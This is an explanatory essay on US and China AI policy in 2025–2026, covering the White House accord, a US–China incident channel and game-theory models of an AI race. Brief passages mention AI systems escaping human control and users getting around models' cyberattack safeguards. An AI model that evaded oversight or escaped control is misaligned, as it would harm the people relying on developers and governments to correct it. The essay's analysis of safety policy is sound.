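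In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Most of its roughly 90 measures would remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres and power supplies, or help American companies sell AI to allies. The plan also recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, and government tests of frontier models for threats to national security. The administration evidently took some of the dangers seriously but expected to deal with them without slowing anyone down.

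In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies could not compete if they faced fifty different sets of rules. In June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Trump responded to Amodei's essay the day after it appeared. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never happen. On the same day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us".

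In most industries a country that comes second can still do well. A race in AI is worth almost any sacrifice to win only if the winner gains a lasting advantage, and AI powerful enough to provide that could also do enormous damage if its developers lost control of it. Trump expects the winner to gain such an advantage but dismisses the danger. Garekar reports that Trump told a conference in Los Angeles by telephone that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. He may be right about the robots, but he would still have to explain how AI could decide a contest between great powers without being able to seriously harm the country that built it.

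Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Meanwhile David Sacks, who still advises him, was again alleging regulatory capture. The two objections conflict, because rules captured by the companies would protect them and so would be unlikely to bankrupt them.

Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is hard to reconcile with the president's argument that slowing down would give China the victory. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, the companies asking for a slowdown build most of the United States' frontier models. If the president is right, the government should object to a voluntary slowdown too. If a voluntary slowdown is harmless, a compulsory one of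 the same length should be no more dangerous, and it would also bind the companies that did not volunteer. The 1,134 employees of AI companies had asked for something close to this in July. They wanted the government to develop the means to pace the whole industry, which no company can do alone.

### Exceptions to the refusal

The administration had already restricted frontier AI that June, when it banned two of Anthropic's advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks. Garekar reports that the administration had to rely on export-control law because the United States has no AI safety law. The ban shows that the government can intervene when it wants to, and that officials did not expect so short an interruption to lose the race. It is weak evidence about how a long pause in development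 would go, because it was brief and applied to two finished models.

Trump has also made exceptions that help China. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip though not the company's best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a government that thought everything depended on winning the race would be unlikely to sell its rival powerful chips.

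The sales may not have achieved much anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips. In November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again and extended them to chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres.

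### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI of every kind. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of checks:

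1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
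4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties for now, though it says that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks treated it as settling the matter.

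Amodei got a weaker version of the first step in his plan. Outside auditors will assess each company's controls, but the signatories did not promise them the permanent, employee-level access that Anthropic had offered, and nobody agreed to slow down.

Large companies have long had similar checks on their accounts. The American energy company Enron had an outside auditor and an independent audit committee, but neither stopped it from hiding enormous debts before it collapsed in 2001. Congress then set legal standards for audit committees and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The accord provides no such body, so a company that ignores its auditor risks only embarrassment.

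### A channel for AI incidents

The US government was more willing to talk to China than Trump's remarks suggested. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks. Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the idea during Xi's state visit later that week.

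*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements together. They are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and China's State Council to "AI incidents". Both promise a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought such steps could stop problems from escalating. Two months after the announcements, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

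The model for the channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline didn't limit any weapons, but the two governments signed the partial test ban less than two months later. They had been negotiating on tests for years, so the treaty owed little to the hotline. Still, the sequence shows that rivals can begin with communication and later agree to limits.

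By November the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

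Neither agreement affects how fast anyone develops AI. Bessent said American laboratories still had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### How China sees the call to slow down

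Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for all countries to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit, but neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

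Amodei had given the ministry reason to be suspicious. He had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Chinese officials could see a global slowdown on those terms as similar to the nuclear freeze they had refused, which would have kept China behind.

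Asia Times reports that before the September summit, Chinese commentators also saw American interest in AI talks as a sign of weakness. They thought Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls and believed these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

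Xi has asked for coordination on safety. At the Shenzhen meeting he said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Official summaries present leaders as they want to be seen, so this one is better evidence of what China is willing to discuss than of what it would sign.

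### China's own rules

China already regulates AI more heavily than the American government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their products must also respect "core socialist values", so much of the system is censorship. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

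These rules count against Johnson's claim that regulation by Congress would lose the race, because Chinese companies have remained close competitors while getting official approval for their products. He could reply that they would have made more progress without the rules, which is possible, but their shortage of advanced chips is probably a bigger handicap.

For someone worried about superintelligence, Chinese regulation still has a large gap. The 2023 rules apply to services for the public and exempt models that a company develops and uses only internally. An AI system that helped its developer build a stronger successor could therefore be very dangerous before it needed any approval. Official guidance from 2025 lists loss of human control as a risk, but companies can ignore guidance more easily than a licence requirement.

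### How far behind China is

Castillo and Chan write that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. On broader measures, Chinese models trail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese model had been about seven months behind the best American one on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind", but he was defending American chip policy at the time.

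A lead of seven months gives the United States some room to slow down without trusting anyone. One 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei proposes, would use up less than half of it. But the wait would apply to every new frontier model. If each wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies lost no time, the lead would disappear during the third wait.

The American lead would last longer during a pause if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Developers everywhere learn from published research and from the leading products. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training a model on the output of OpenAI's models. A company that learns this way would have less to copy if the leading developers slowed down. Nobody knows how large this effect is, so it would be a poor basis for an open-ended pause, but it makes a short pause safer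 than warnings about China overtaking the United States imply.

### Two versions of the race

People who make the race argument usually assume that their own country can choose whether to slow down but that its rival will race regardless. Johnson, for example, assumes that Congress has this choice but that China will race whatever Congress does. A Chinese official could reason the same way about the United States. Each side would then cite the other's conduct as proof that slowing down was impossible, although both were free to do it.

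A simple game can compare holding back with racing. Suppose the United States and China each choose one, and racing is perfectly safe. The numbers in each box are invented, with the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Grace's ordinary arms race, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get a payoff of 1, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a government would still gain by racing even if it were certain its rival would hold back.

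Inspections could solve it. Suppose that inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheating country early, and that the other country then races too, leaving both with 1. On average, cheating pays:

5 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d

This is less than 3 if d is more than one half. Even governments that did not fear accidents could therefore keep an agreement if each had a better than even chance of catching the other in time.

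If a country that races alone has a 30% chance of an accident that turns its gain of 5 into a loss of 5, its average result falls to 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Grace's game with a risk of disaster, each country's best move is now to copy the other, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. If q is the chance that China holds back, the United States' expected payoff is 3q if it holds back and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q if it races. It should hold back if q is more than one half.

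For simplicity, the table leaves out the harm an accident would do to a country that held back, and the accidents that could happen when both countries race. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an accident whenever anyone races, and that an accident leaves both countries with −5. A country that holds back alone then gets −1.5, and each country gets −0.8 if both race. Each country's best replies are the same as before, but the payoff from a mutual race is now negative.

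In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a computer security company, compared the race with China to the nuclear arms race and said that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. He had suspected that the companies' calls to slow down were just for show, but after Trump's response he decided that their sincerity hardly mattered, because two great powers had enormous incentives to keep going.

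Trump and Amodei disagree partly about which table is accurate. If the warnings are a hoax, the safe version is accurate, and American restraint without inspections would give China an advantage. But persuading Washington of the danger would not be enough if Beijing still believed racing was safe, because a government that sees no danger will race whatever its rival does. Reports of serious accidents could help both governments form the same view of the risk, which makes the incident channel more useful than its modest terms suggest. However, each government would have to believe the other's reports, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed even Amodei's public warning as a disguised attempt to hold China back.

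### Racing to the precipice

Governments and companies can also race more or less carefully. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

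Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with no enmity does not mind who succeeds, but if its enmity is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The case of two teams that know each other's capabilities is easy to work out. Suppose that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The follower can win by choosing a level of safety just below s − Δ. It will do so if that chance of success is worth more to it than the leader's victory, which is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore stay in front only if its own level of safety is no higher than:

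s = Δ / e

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more enmity between teams and a larger number of teams can each raise the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it would have to give up to win.

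This complicates the plans to publish perplexity scores and other measures of progress. But the model assumes that teams cannot make agreements or inspect each other's safety work. Publishing an AI system's capabilities may intensify a race, while letting inspectors check a rival's safety work could calm it. The White House accord and the evaluators that Amodei proposes mostly concern safety, though the evaluators would have to keep secret what they learned about capabilities.

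The formula also helps explain why people who fear AI accidents disagree about chip controls. Keeping advanced chips from China may increase the United States' lead, which allows more safety, but it may also increase enmity, which reduces safety. If both doubled, the leader would be no safer than before. Amodei is betting that the lead will grow more, while Guo's reply suggests that the enmity is growing too.

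Someone who would take any risk to avoid coming second to China is acting as though a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction, which few people would say if asked. The model is too simple to predict real accidents, but using it requires people who call for victory to say how bad they think defeat would be.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

Supporters of the race have good reason to doubt agreements. Software is much harder to verify than chips are to count, because a better training method may be only a few pages of code. A country that discovers a nuclear treaty violation still has its own weapons and can build more, but one that wrongly trusted its rival over superintelligence might never recover.

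In the table for the dangerous race, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0, but −10 might be closer if it loses its independence for good. That changes the result a great deal, because the United States should then hold back only if it is about 92% sure that China will do the same. No American government is likely to be that sure of China, and China has no better reason to trust the United States.

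If inspectors had a 90% chance of exposing a secret project in time for the other country to respond, the confidence each side needs would fall from 92% to about 37%. Inspectors would have some time to find it, because on Carlsmith's figures a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about two years to catch up. If they had a one-in-four chance of finding it every three months, they would have a 90% chance over two years. Nobody has shown that inspectors could do that well, and a project with more chips or a lucky discovery would leave them less time.

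The risk of a permanent mistake is therefore a strong argument against relying on trust alone in an agreement, and for working on verification now. It is a weak argument for racing, because a superintelligence that escapes human control cannot be recalled either. People in a country that loses the race may one day regain their freedom, but an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to try again.

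### Burnham's proposed compact

Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, but on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, he warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

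The United States and China have already accepted parts of this. Both have agreed to a channel for incidents and to human involvement in major military decisions. Xi has also endorsed human control in general, and Trump has signed an accord that includes independent audits. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump opposed global rules on AI less than two weeks before Burnham spoke. A compact vague enough for Trump to sign might add little to what the two countries have already promised.

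Burnham's outline doesn't limit how fast or how far companies may develop AI, so the compact would not slow anyone down by itself. It might be most useful for establishing the reporting and checks that any later limit would need. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. Britain could require independent checks at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, without the consent of Washington or Beijing, and waiting for international principles would delay them.
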